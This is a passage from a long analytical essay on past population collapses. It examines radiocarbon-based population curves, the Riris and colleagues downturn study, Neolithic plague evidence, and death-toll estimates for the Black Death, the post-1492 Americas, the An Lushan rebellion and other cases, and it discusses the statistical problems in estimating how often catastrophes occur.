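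Archaeologists add these spreads together, year by year. In an invented example, suppose a hearth in one village dates to between 3050 and 2950 BC and a wheat grain in another dates to between 3000 and 2900 BC, with a 1 per cent chance for each year in either range. The sum is 1 per cent for each year from 3050 to 3000, 2 per cent from 3000 to 2950, and 1 per cent from 2950 to 2900. With thousands of dates, the total becomes a curve that should rise and fall with the population.

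Researchers usually compare the curve with a fitted trend of steady growth, which also allows for older remains having had longer to decay. They then simulate many sets of dates that a population following this trend would have left. They count a downturn where the real curve falls below the range that covers 90 per cent of the simulations. Because a downturn is measured against expected growth, a population could in principle enter one without shrinking much.

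The test also produces false alarms. Even if the population never departed from the trend, the curve would lie below a 90 per cent range about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly 500 years in a 10,000-year record.

### What can distort the curve

Archaeologists study some sites and periods more than others. A wealthy project may pay for dozens of dates at one site, while a rescue excavation at an equally large site pays for two. Researchers usually correct for this by merging dates from the same site that are close together in time. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* points out that this treats a town and a hamlet as equal. It also describes a comparison in which the merged dates broadly agreed with counts of ancient dwellings but differed over short periods. Merging also can't correct for whole periods that archaeologists neglected. *Positive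 feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* reports many dates from southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after, which probably reflects what interested the excavators.

Many remains never yield a date. *Challenges in sample processing within radiocarbon dating* (Becerra-Valdivia, Leal-Cervantes and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of Oxford University's radiocarbon laboratory. For common materials such as bone, teeth and charcoal, between 11 and 21 per cent of samples failed, mostly because too little carbon had survived. About a tenth of the sites in the records had no date. Failures depend on soil and climate, so they skew the record towards places where carbon survives well. In one project on Stone Age sites, about half of the bones from cool northern Spain were fit for dating, compared with only 12 per cent of those from the warmer south.

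The calibration curve also adds false peaks and dips, as the dispute over Rapa Nui showed. Researchers can correct for these with simulations because they know the shape of the curve. They have no comparable record of the sites that rivers washed away or the remains that acid soils dissolved, so these losses are harder to correct.

One independent check on radiocarbon dates uses cemeteries, because a growing population has many children and therefore buries many young people. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that both cemeteries and radiocarbon dates indicate growth after farming arrived. Both also show a later fall, but it is statistically significant only in the dates, because the cemetery data have wide margins of error.

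### Sixteen regions and 154 downturns

The largest comparison of this kind is *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). Riris, Silva and colleagues collected published radiocarbon studies of 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, covering 30,000 years in all, and reanalysed the dates with a single method. They found 154 downturns, with a median of 8.5 per region. They left out studies that reported no downturns, so the number per region is probably too high for the world as a whole.

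Half of the downturns lasted less than 98 years. About 30 per cent lasted 50 years or less, and 29 of the 154 lasted more than 500 years. In the slowest, which began in the Near East around 6200 BC, the population took 2,070 years to reach its lowest point. Riris and colleagues could not identify a clear cause for 65 downturns. They attributed 48 to the environment, most often drought, and 33 to a mixture of environmental and cultural causes.

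They measured each downturn in two ways. Let b be the level of the curve at the start, x its lowest level and e its level at the end:

Resistance = 1 − 2(b − x) / [b + (b − x)]

Resilience = 2(b − x) / [(b − x) + |b − e|] − 1

The vertical bars mean absolute value. Resistance measures how well the population withstood the shock, from 0 for a total loss to 1 for no fall. Resilience measures how much of the loss the population regained by the end of the downturn. Suppose a population falls from 100 to 60 and then rises to 90. Its resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43, and its resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6.

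Neither number is a simple percentage. A resistance of 0.5 means the population fell by a third, and a resistance of 0.33 means it fell by half. Riris and colleagues report that 53 of the 154 downturns, about a third, had resistance values that "drop more than 50%" from the earlier level. If they meant values below 0.5, those 53 downturns were falls of more than a third, and probably not all of them halved the population.

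The typical loss was smaller. Downturns caused by the environment had the lowest median resistance, 0.65, which corresponds to a fall of about 21 per cent. The median resilience was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78 per cent of the loss. In 86 per cent of cases the curve was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, often because another downturn soon followed.

Riris and colleagues found 17 downturns in 9,950 years in the Cape region of South Africa, and three in 4,000 years in Korea. If a third of downturns halved the population, this happened about once every 1,700 years in the Cape and once every 3,900 years in Korea. That is a chance of roughly 3 to 6 per cent per century in a given region. The true rate was probably lower, because some of these falls took much longer than a century and others may not have halved the population. Large regional falls were therefore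 common over thousands of years but rare within a single lifetime.

### Whether repeated crises made populations hardier

Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one (greater resistance) and recovered better (greater resilience). Frequency explained about 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of that in resilience. Almost nothing else they tested, including the type of disaster, made a consistent difference.

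They also found that farmers and herders had significantly more downturns than hunter-gatherers and most other groups. They suggest that farming exposed people to more shocks, and that people learned to cope through repeated exposure, for example by strengthening the networks through which neighbouring groups shared knowledge. The New York Times (2024) quotes Riris as saying, "Over time, you will suffer less, essentially". He and his colleagues call this mechanism speculative, and compare it to forests, where frequent small disturbances also seem to help the forest as a whole recover.

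The study's measure of frequency has a serious flaw. It divides the running count of downturns in a region by the length of the downturn being scored, not by the time over which the downturns occurred. A region's first downturn therefore scores 20 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 2 if it lasts 500, so short downturns count as frequent almost by definition. Since a population has less time to shrink in a short downturn, some link between "frequency" and resistance would appear even if nobody had learned anything from earlier downturns. Dividing by the time since the record began would give a fairer test.

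The resilience score is also flawed because it drops when a population grows past its starting level. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and then rises to 110 scores 0.6, the same as one that rises only to 90. One that rises to 150 scores below zero, which is worse than no recovery at all. Riris and colleagues recognise that negative scores mean growth past the starting level. They found 11 such cases in central China, Korea and the Caribbean, and concluded that these populations recovered unusually fast. But their statistical model still treats the scores as low resilience.

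Even with better measures, cause and effect could run the other way. A population that recovers quickly has more time for another downturn before the record ends than one that takes a thousand years to recover. Populations that died out have no later downturns to count. Riris and colleagues sensibly allow for lasting differences between regions and argue that errors from the calibration curve are unlikely to be systematic, but neither step addresses any of these problems.

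The historian John Haldon, who was not involved in the research, raised a different objection in the New York Times. He thought the findings might hold over very long periods but would not help governments plan for the near term. Riris largely agreed and was reluctant to draw advice from the results, since people living through a 500-year collapse would take little comfort in learning that it could have lasted 1,000. Haldon also took the study as evidence that climate is humanity's greatest weakness. That is a fair reading of the known causes, but over 40 per cent of the downturns have no known cause.

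### Booms and busts among Europe's first farmers

Europe's radiocarbon record is the densest and has been debated the longest. In 2013 archaeologists analysed 7,944 dates from 12 regions of western Europe, covering roughly 6000 to 2000 BC. In ten of the regions, the population grew unusually fast when farming arrived and then dropped back to the long-term trend. In Scotland and Ireland it fell well below the trend. Most regions had at least one decline that looked as large as 30 to 60 per cent, the range historians give for Europe's losses in the Black Death.

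Some of these people may have moved away. But the populations of Ireland, Scotland and southern England rose and fell at about the same time, so migration between them can't explain the losses. The dates did not match any of the climate records the researchers checked. The researchers suggested that farmers had exhausted the soil or grown too numerous, but had no direct evidence of either.

Critics have questioned both the data and the pattern. Becerra-Valdivia and colleagues cite an argument that acid soils destroyed bone in Jutland, Denmark, one of the 12 regions. Too many of the remaining dates would then come from periods when people piled up shells, which survive better. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimated population from settlements instead, and found no steep fall after the early growth in central Europe or southern Scandinavia. It found the main increase in the late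 fourth and early third millennia BC, when other evidence indicates a decline. Averages over such large areas could hide local crashes, but the disagreement makes the 30 to 60 per cent losses less certain.

Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, looked for a cause by simulating villages on a map of Europe. Radiocarbon dates showed that populations typically took about 500 years to swing from high to low. When only climate affected harvests in the model, the swings typically took about 200 years and were too small, even after the researchers doubled the effect of climate.

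In the other version, villages also split as they grew, and some of the migrants attacked occupied places. Winners could become raiders and attack other neighbours, spreading violence through crowded regions until few targets were left. This produced population cycles of about the right length and size. The simulation shows that conflict could have caused the busts, but it did not include disease or exhausted soil. Kondor and colleagues also assume that a defeated village disappears, but acknowledge that many survivors would have joined other villages. The model's busts therefore include people who fled as well as people who died.

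Other researchers still favour climate as the explanation. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links Europe's booms and busts to changes in the sun, and *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* reports that populations around the Baltic responded to climate, based on 1,960 dates from 608 sites. The evidence doesn't yet settle the cause. It is also unclear whether farming led to busts elsewhere, which Roe and Hinz (2024) set out to investigate with worldwide data in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*.

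The speed of these changes is better established. According to the study of solar activity, regional populations mostly grew or shrank by less than 0.5 per cent a year. Even at 0.5 per cent a year, a population would take about 140 years to halve, so most of these busts look more like declines over several generations than single catastrophes.

### Plague and the Neolithic decline

Between about 3350 and 2950 BC, people in much of northern Europe stopped building large stone tombs, and far fewer human remains date from these centuries. Archaeologists call this the Neolithic decline. The dates suggest that the population fell. Researchers can test this with ancient DNA, which can show whether the people in the tombs carried diseases and whether their descendants stayed.

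Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, sequenced DNA from 108 people buried in Sweden and Denmark. They found *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, in 18 of them (17 per cent). The true share may have been higher, because the bacterium's DNA often doesn't survive in detectable amounts. When other researchers used a different DNA test on known plague victims, they detected it in only 37 per cent of teeth and 6 per cent of bones. Seersholm's team also reconstructed a family tree of 38 people over six generations from one Swedish tomb, and found three separate outbreaks in about 120 years. In one branch of the family, nearly everyone in the last two generations seems to have had the same strain, and the branch then ended.

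This shows that plague was common, but not that it depopulated the region. Survivors buried the dead, and the ages of the people in the tombs do not suggest sudden mass death. These strains also lacked the gene that lets the bacterium survive in fleas, so they could not have spread as bubonic plague did in the Middle Ages. A related strain later circulated across Europe and Asia for over 2,000 years without noticeably reducing the population.

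A tomb at Bury, north of Paris, gives clearer evidence of a population change. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026), Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues compared people buried there before and after a long gap in its use. The earlier group, from around 3200 to 3100 BC, included unusually many children and adolescents. The later group had over 80 per cent of its ancestry from Neolithic Iberia and included no close relatives of the earlier people. Pollen shows that forest grew back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would if farmers had abandoned their fields.

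Together, the genetic and pollen evidence makes a real population decline much more likely than a change in burial customs. It doesn't show how many people died, or whether the region lost half its population within a century. Only 3 of 74 people in the earlier group had detectable plague, and the decline came at different times in different parts of Europe. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues think that disease and environmental problems may have gradually reduced the population, leaving room for newcomers. In Scandinavia, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced the farmers almost entirely.

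Early plague could be deadly. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) reports plague bacteria in 18 of 46 people from four Siberian cemeteries. The dead at the largest cemetery belonged to a few families and probably died within a few decades. Unusually many were children aged about 8 to 11. These outbreaks make it more plausible that plague also killed many farmers in Sweden. But they weaken the idea that crowded farming villages made such epidemics possible, because the Lake Baikal people lived in small, mobile groups and kept no livestock.

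The Siberian outbreak also shows that an epidemic can add dates to the radiocarbon record just when the population is falling, because the dead left a cluster of datable skeletons. If the population recovered within a generation or two, the loss would probably fall within the margins of error. The radiocarbon record consists mostly of slow, partial declines, which are the kind it detects best, and it could easily miss a sudden disaster followed by a quick recovery.

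## How many people the worst recorded disasters cost

Tax registers, censuses and chronicles from the past two thousand years record some of the sudden disasters that radiocarbon dates miss, and researchers can check these records against pollen and DNA. Estimates of the population losses in most of the worst disasters still differ by a factor of two or more, often because nobody knows how many people were alive beforehand.

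### The Black Death

The Black Death spread through Europe between 1347 and 1352. It killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans and about a tenth of humanity, according to the usual estimates, as given in A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Europe's population took two centuries to recover.

The evidence for losses as high as half comes from a few places. According to *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022), nineteenth-century historians estimated from chronicles that a quarter or more of Europeans had died. Later historians used administrative records to calculate death rates in parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, some of them 50 per cent or more. Others then applied such rates to places like Bohemia and Finland, where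 no direct evidence of the plague survives. Many of the records come from towns, where crowding may have made plague deadlier, although at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside.

Izdebski and colleagues used pollen to test whether the Black Death killed half the population everywhere. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less of it, and trees should have spread over the abandoned fields. The team gathered 1,634 pollen samples from 261 lakes and wetlands, grouped them into 21 regions, and compared each region's average cereal pollen in 1250–1350 with its average in 1351–1450. They first tried the method on Sweden and Poland, where the results matched records of the tax each country sent to the pope.

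Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In central Italy, forest also grew back. But in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe, grain farming held steady or expanded.

This is good evidence that the plague did not halve the population everywhere, but weaker evidence that some regions escaped. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region's grain fields grew steadily from 50 units in 1250 to 100 in 1350, fell to 75 after the plague and grew back to 100 by 1450. The average is 75 before the plague and about 88 after it, so the test would show an increase even though a quarter of the fields had gone out of use. This is a realistic concern for Poland, which was settling new land at the time. Izdebski and colleagues also compared 1325–1350 with 1351–1375, and in 16 of 19 regions the change went in the same direction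 as in the longer comparison. This supports their result, but with about six samples per site for the whole 200 years, many sites would have none in a given 25-year period. The study also has too little data for the Low Countries and for central and northern England, where historians have studied the plague closely.

Some of the loss also came after 1352. Nielsen cites an estimate that England lost about 20 per cent of its people between 1348 and 1350 and 50 per cent by 1400. Plague returned in the late 1350s and early 1360s, and such recurrences help explain why recovery took so long. Nearly all the missing people had died. Some villagers moved to towns or better land, which emptied the poorer fields but did not change the total for Europe.

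The share of humanity that died depends on how many people died outside Europe. Half of Europe was about 50 million people, and Nielsen's figures imply a world population of about 380 million, so a quarter to half of Europe would be 7 to 13 per cent of humanity. Nielsen's total of 19.7 per cent would require at least 25 million more deaths in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Steinhardt's 27.2 per cent would require more than twice that number. Izdebski and colleagues point out that some estimates for Africa and Asia draw on the same few European case studies. About a tenth of humanity is therefore the best-supported figure, and the higher ones rest on the weakest evidence.

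### The Americas after 1492

The Indigenous peoples of the Americas lost a much larger share of their population, but over a much longer time. Koch, Brierley and colleagues estimate in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019) that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600, a fall of 90 per cent.

Scholars have disputed the starting population for a century. Estimates for the whole hemisphere run from about 8 million to 112 million. The lowest come from treating colonial censuses as if they described the population before the epidemics. Researchers reached some of the highest by taking a later count, assuming that a certain share of people had died, and calculating the original population. Those estimates can't serve as evidence of how many died, because they depend on an assumed death rate.

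Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them up in every possible combination. Half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The team did not judge the quality of the estimates, so this range describes the spread of scholars' opinions. It is probably also too narrow, because many combinations pair a high estimate for one region with a low one for another, and these partly cancel out. But a method that overcounts Mexico probably overcounts Peru as well, in which case the errors would add up.

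The dispute over the starting population affects the number of people lost more than the share. If 6 million people were left in 1600, the population had fallen by 85 per cent from 41 million, long the standard estimate, or by 95 per cent from 112 million. Only very low starting estimates make the share much smaller.

The evidence is better for some regions. A census of central Mexico in 1568 counted 2.7 million people. The population had fallen by 87 per cent in 50 years if 20 million people lived there before the Spanish arrived in 1519, or by 73 per cent if 10 million did. In the heartland of the Inca Empire, the population fell from about 9 million to 670,000 by 1620. Archaeologists found that the population of the Jemez province, in what is now the south-western United States, fell by 87 per cent between 1541 and 1640.

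The Caribbean figures are much less certain. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported 4 million people on Hispaniola when Columbus arrived, and a census in 1508 counted 60,000. Koch and colleagues describe this as a loss of 85 per cent, but a fall from 4 million to 60,000 is a loss of 98.5 per cent. A loss of 85 per cent fits a starting population of 400,000, close to what most scholars estimate for the whole Caribbean.

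DNA evidence confirms that the population fell severely. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity of Indigenous Southern Mexicans* examined 33 people and found that the number of people passing on their genes fell by 95 per cent, from about 94,100 to 4,800. But the margins of error are wide, and the lowest point came about 200 years ago, much later than the records suggest. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes another study, of 200 ancient and modern genomes, in which the number of women passing on their genes halved around the time Europeans arrived. Neither result gives a death rate, because both cover only people who passed on their genes.

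Changes in vegetation offer weaker support. Farmers in the Americas used fire to clear land, so Koch and colleagues looked at 24 charcoal records from there. Burning declined in 12 of them during the sixteenth century, but the team attributes only six of those declines to the loss of people. A wetter climate could also have reduced fires. At seven of 14 sites with pollen records, researchers linked vegetation changes to depopulation after Europeans arrived, but at four others people used the land more than before.

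Disease was the main cause, and it came in waves. If eight new diseases had arrived one after another and each had killed 30 per cent of the people still alive, about 6 per cent of the population would have been left (0.7⁸). This assumes that every disease reached everyone and that the population did not grow in between, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But war, slavery and forced resettlement also killed people, and crops failed where too few were healthy enough to tend them. The fall of 54.5 million is the difference between two population estimates, so it includes children who were never born as well as people who died early.

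In an article for the broadcaster PRI (2019), Koch and his co-authors put the toll at 56 million, about 10 per cent of the world's people, and call it the largest mortality event in history relative to world population. The Black Death probably killed a similar share in far less time. The worst decade in the Americas may have been the 1520s, when smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of people in both Mexico and the Inca lands. If Mexico had 20 million people and the Inca heartland 9 million, that is roughly 9 to 14 million deaths, or 2 to 3 per cent of humanity. The epidemics were therefore a 1% event but fell well short of a 10% event.

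Recovery took centuries, and in many places the new inhabitants were not descended from the people who had lost the land. The population of the Americas returned to about 60 million by the mid-1800s, largely because of European migrants, enslaved Africans and their descendants. Mexico did not reach 20 million people until about 1940. In North America the losses came later and more gradually. According to the historian Kathleen DuVal, whose work is described in Nautilus, Native people were the majority there until the mid-1700s.

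### The An Lushan rebellion

In December 755 the general An Lushan rebelled against China's Tang dynasty, and the war lasted until 763. The census recorded 52.9 million people in 755 and 16.9 million in 764. If all 36 million missing people had died, the war would have killed two-thirds of the empire's population and, as The China Project's *The end of China's golden age* notes, about a sixth of humanity.

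Most historians reject that reading. After the war, several northern provinces with about a quarter of the empire's people no longer sent taxes to the central government. That alone would have removed about 13 million people from the register, more than a third of the drop, even if nobody there had died. Other people fled south, entered tax-exempt religious orders or lived in districts where officials had stopped counting. The fighting was also intermittent and mostly confined to a few provinces, with little of it south of the Yangzi.

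The average registered household had 5.9 people in 755 and 5.8 in 764. If war and hunger had killed two-thirds of the population, many surviving families should have been smaller, although some survivors would have joined relatives. The nearly constant household size fits better with officials losing track of whole households.

The economic historian Deng (2003), in *Fact or Fiction?*, argues that scholars are too quick to reject China's official counts. Accurate registers helped officials win promotion, the law punished people who hid from the census, and overlapping taxes on people, households and land made it hard to escape notice. He complains that modern researchers often prefer a smooth curve to the recorded figures. His argument supports the count of 53 million in 755, which is close to modern estimates. It gives much less support to the count of 764, because all of these checks depend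 on a government that controls its villages. Deng accepts that the Qing dynasty lost control of much of the population during the Taiping Rebellion in the 1850s.

Matthew White, who compiles death tolls for wars and massacres, first used a figure of 36 million and later reduced it to 13 million. The lower figure would be about a quarter of the empire's people and, with the world population that Nielsen uses, 5 to 6 per cent of humanity. It also comes from the censuses, and nobody has an independent count. MacAskill warns in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that estimates of deaths in pre-industrial wars, and of the world's population at the time, are both highly uncertain.

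It is equally unclear how long the population took to recover. The register of 855 listed just over half as many households as the register of 755, but many provinces still governed themselves, so the count may have been incomplete. Modern estimates for around the year 1000 range from 66 to 100 million people, so China's population had probably recovered within 250 years and may have done so much sooner.

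### The first plague pandemic

Plague reached Egypt in 541 and Constantinople, the capital of the Byzantine (Eastern Roman) Empire, in 542. At least 18 more outbreaks followed by 750. DNA evidence shows that the same bacterium caused this pandemic and the Black Death, but historians still disagree about whether the earlier pandemic was a demographic disaster.

*Modeling the Justinianic Plague* reports that some historians believe the plague killed between a quarter and half of the empire's people within a few years, and link it to the end of the ancient world. Others think such figures are exaggerated, and point out that inscriptions and lakebed pollen show no major change in population. Pollen shows heavy losses in several parts of Europe after 1347, so the absence of a similar signal in the sixth century is evidence against the highest estimates. But as with the Black Death, pollen can't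 rule out a smaller loss.

The high estimates are inconsistent. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives a toll of 15 to 100 million, which it equates with 25 to 60 per cent of the empire and about 19 per cent of humanity. But by Nielsen's figures the world had only about 200 million people, so 100 million would be half of humanity, and the empire was far too small to lose that many.

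*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a more careful estimate that the first wave, from 541 to 544, killed 20 per cent of the empire's population, or about 5.6 million people. Scholars' estimates of the losses rise to between 33 and 50 per cent by the year 600. The 20 per cent figure comes from applying Constantinople's death rate to the whole empire. Constantinople was a crowded port, so this has the same weakness as using a few hard-hit towns to represent medieval Europe. But tax revenue fell and wages later rose, as one would expect if many workers had died.

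This plague is one of only two 10% events on Steinhardt's list, so its size matters. A loss of 5.6 million people would be less than 3 per cent of humanity. Nielsen cites a larger estimate of 48 million for the empire's population, but even 30 per cent of that would be only about 7 per cent of humanity. The plague was a 10% event only if it killed close to half the people in that larger empire, or very large numbers beyond its borders, where the evidence is even thinner. Nobody knows how far the population fell or, therefore, how long it took to recover.

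### The Maya lowlands and Cahokia

The Maya cities of the southern lowlands emptied between about 800 and 1000. Koch and colleagues cite a recent estimate that 7 to 11 million people lived there between 650 and 800. Archaeologists get such totals by counting the remains of buildings and guessing how many were occupied at the same time, so the error could be large.

Few people lived in much of this area afterwards. Most estimates of Central America's population around 1500, from Guatemala to Panama, are between 4.75 and 6 million, which is less than the estimate for the lowlands seven centuries earlier. The two areas overlap only partly, because the lowlands extend into Mexico. But Koch and colleagues also report that some of the old Maya cities and fields were still empty or little used when Europeans arrived, so any recovery must have taken more than 500 years.

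Whether the people died or left depends partly on how many lived farther north. Estimates for the Yucatán peninsula before the Spanish conquest range from 2.3 million to 13 million. If the highest estimate is right, the north could have taken in everyone who left the south, but if the lowest is right, millions must have died or had too few children to replace themselves. Even if most of them died, the loss took one or two centuries, so it was probably well under 1 per cent of humanity in any one decade.

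Cahokia is a smaller case with better evidence about the surrounding area. The American Yawp, a university history textbook, notes that Cahokia had more people than London in the twelfth century. After it emptied, nobody rebuilt it as a city.

A study of radiocarbon dates from 18 river basins suggests that some of the people moved to other regions. According to the Desert Research Institute's release *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans*, populations in the interior fell between 1080 and 1300, while those in regions such as the Great Lakes, New England and California remained stable. Archaeology's *Making History* reports that several of these regions grew, probably because people fled drought and war in the interior.

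But migration within a continent can't reduce its total population. The same study found that the Native population of North America fell by at least 30 per cent between its peak around 1150 and the arrival of Europeans. Unless millions of people left for Mexico, which seems unlikely, deaths exceeded births. A fall of 30 per cent over 350 years is about 0.1 per cent a year, so a slight but lasting excess of deaths over births could explain it without mass death.

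### How the cases compare

The table's column for the worst decade shows the share of the world's people who died in each disaster's deadliest ten years. The shares for the Americas, the Byzantine Empire and the Maya are rough calculations from the figures above.

| Region | Share of people lost | Duration | Time to recover | Share of humanity in the worst decade | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
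| Europe, Black Death | 25–50%, very uneven | About 5 years | About 200 years | 7–13% from Europe alone | High that losses were huge, moderate on the total |
| The Americas after 1492 | About 90% | About a century | More than 300 years, largely through newcomers | 2–3% | High that most people were lost, low on the number |
| China, An Lushan rebellion | Perhaps 25%; census drop of 68% | 8 years | Probably under 250 years | 5–6%; 15% if the census drop were all deaths | Low |
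| Byzantine Empire, first plague wave | Disputed, from little to 50% | About 4 years | Unknown | Under 3% at a 20% loss; up to 12% at the highest | Low |
| Maya southern lowlands | Probably most, through death or departure | 100–200 years | More than 500 years | Well under 1% | Moderate that the region emptied, low on deaths |
| Cahokia | Nearly all, half within 50 years | About 150 years | Never, as a city | Close to 0% | High that it emptied, low on deaths |

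Regions have clearly lost most of their people more than once, but mostly over generations. Nielsen lists two other losses of around a tenth of humanity, and both were also slow. One is the Mongol conquests, which lasted 35 years in his account. The other follows the Red Eyebrows Revolt in China, where he counts a fall of 29 million people between AD 2 and 88. White attributes only 10 million deaths to that revolt, and the rest of the fall has the same problem as the An Lushan figures. Four or five recorded catastrophes could have killed a tenth of humanity within a century. Only the Black Death probably did so within a decade, though the first plague pandemic possibly did too.

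The largest losses also tended to combine disease with other hardships. Koch and colleagues list eight epidemics that struck populations with little or no immunity. Smallpox killed 20 to 25 per cent of Icelanders in 1707–1709 and 30 per cent of people in Japan in 735. The two deadliest epidemics on the list killed 80 per cent in Mexico in 1545–1548 and 87 per cent in the Pacific Northwest in the 1830s, and both struck places that outsiders were conquering or settling. Eight cases involving different diseases can't prove that conquest made the difference, but they fit accounts of people who were too few, too hungry or too displaced to care for the sick.

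The link with hunger is less direct. Izdebski and colleagues say nobody has shown that earlier famines made Europeans more likely to die of the Black Death. But bad harvests did help the plague travel. Italian cities ran short of grain in the mid-1340s, and when trade with the Black Sea reopened in 1347, the grain ships brought the plague. It hardly spread in north-western Italy, which did not depend on imported grain.

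## Whether the known cases are a fair sample

Archaeologists tend to dig where they expect to find something, and historians can count only the disasters that left a trace. The known cases therefore differ from the full set of past societies in ways that can raise or lower the estimated rate of collapse. So few of the largest disasters are known that chance alone can change their estimated rate many-fold. There can be no recorded case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

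### Famous ruins and ordinary droughts

Rapa Nui's statues and the story of its collapse have attracted an unusual amount of research. The radiocarbon study by Lima and colleagues had 244 dates from an island of 164 square kilometres. At that density Ireland would have about 125,000 dates, but the 2013 study of Europe's first farmers had only 7,944 across its twelve regions. A forecaster who lists the best-documented societies will probably include many dramatic endings and few places where nothing much happened.

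Studying only societies that fell also makes common troubles look deadly. Most states survived several invasions or droughts before they ended, so Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, calls it cherry-picking to blame the last one. Suppose that 90 of 100 states suffered a severe drought and that 20 of the 100 collapsed, 18 of them after a drought. Someone who studied only the 20 would find drought in 90 per cent of collapses. But 72 of the 80 survivors, also 90 per cent, had a drought, so states with a drought were no more likely to collapse than those without.

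The sample that Riris and colleagues used to study downturns has a related weakness, because they left out regions with no reported downturn. Adding 16 such regions with equally long records would halve the average number of downturns per region. The sample is also geographically uneven. Three of the 16 regions are in western North America (Utah, Wyoming and the Yukon), two are in Norway and two in South Africa, but none is in India. The sparsely settled Yukon counts as much as the plains of central China.

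### Better records and more disasters

Gaps in written records, on the other hand, make disasters look rarer than they were. Steinhardt's list has 51 events since 1500 that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, about one a decade. Between AD 1 and 1500 it has 29, about one every fifty years. Of the 17 events that killed at least 1 per cent, 11 happened after 1500 and six in the seventeen centuries before.

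Steinhardt thinks that better records explain much of this. The number of recorded events rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because governments can cause famines too, as China's did shortly before 1961.

If 1% events had been as common before 1500 as afterwards, there should have been about 36 of them. The list has six, so about 30 would be missing. Some certainly could be. When the world had 200 million people, a 1% event meant 2 million deaths, and a famine of that size in India or West Africa might have left no record of its death toll. But 30 is a lot to be missing. Larger disasters should also be harder to miss, so if missing records explained the whole increase, it should be smaller for 1% events than for the full list. Instead, the yearly rate rises about sixfold for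 1% events and fivefold for the full list. This is a weak test because it rests on only six early 1% events, but it leaves open the possibility that part of the increase is real.

Missing records are less of a problem for 10% events. Around AD 500, such an event would have killed about 20 million people, which would very likely have left some trace in Chinese or Mediterranean writing unless nearly all the deaths were in places with few surviving records. Exaggerated death tolls, such as the highest estimates for the Plague of Justinian, are probably a bigger problem.

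### What counts as one case

China can count as one society or many. Kemp describes a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, all of which ended, yet many people would say that Chinese civilisation has never ended. The choice affects any rate of collapses per society.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher lists 20 societies, of which five lost at least half their people and 15, including China, did not. The rate is 25 per cent. A second researcher replaces China with its 22 dynasties and decides that two of them ended with a loss that large. The list now has 41 entries and seven losses, so the rate falls to 17 per cent, though neither researcher has made a mistake about Chinese history.

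Disasters are just as hard to separate from one another. The losses in the Americas after 1492 come to about a tenth of humanity only if a century of epidemics, wars and forced labour counts as one event. Steinhardt's ten-year limit is a consistent rule for such cases, but it excludes slow losses like this one.

Counting by region and century avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as one society. A researcher divides the map into fixed regions and records each century in which a region lost at least half its people. It then doesn't matter whether the Tang and Song dynasties were one society or two. The researcher still has to choose the size of the regions, which affects the count. A small valley empties more often than a subcontinent because its people can walk to the next valley.

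### Neighbours that fall together

Several kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades of 1200 BC, during the same long drought. Counting each as a separate piece of evidence overstates how much is known about collapse. The formula that Hamilton and Walker applied to people also works for societies. If n societies have fates with a correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent cases:

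Effective number of cases = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the outcomes of ten kingdoms have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10/5.5, or about 1.8, so the ten cases would give a forecaster about as much information as two independent ones.

Riris and colleagues assume that downturns are scattered randomly over time and space. Their statistical model allows for one region having several downturns, but not for several regions sharing one cause. They attribute 31 of the 154 downturns to dry conditions. A single drought could plausibly affect Greece, Italy and the Near East, which are all among their regions. Some of the 31 downturns may share the same drought as their cause, which would make the results less certain than they appear.

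Shared causes do not change how often a typical region suffers, but they make simultaneous disasters much more likely. Suppose that each of 16 regions has a 5 per cent chance per century of losing half its people. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least eight do so in the same century is about one in three million. If one cause always strikes all 16 together, the chance is 5 per cent. Real regions fall somewhere between these two cases, so calculating the chance of a worldwide disaster requires knowing how closely the regions' fates are linked, as well as the regional rates.

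### How little one event can show

The Black Death is the only event of the past thousand years that probably killed a tenth of humanity within ten years. One event in a thousand years suggests a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, but quite different rates could easily have produced the same record. If events happen independently at a constant rate and m of them are expected, then:

Chance of exactly k events = exp(−m) × m^k / k!

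Here k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. The usual 95 per cent range leaves out rates at which it would have been surprising to see as many as one event, or as few as one.

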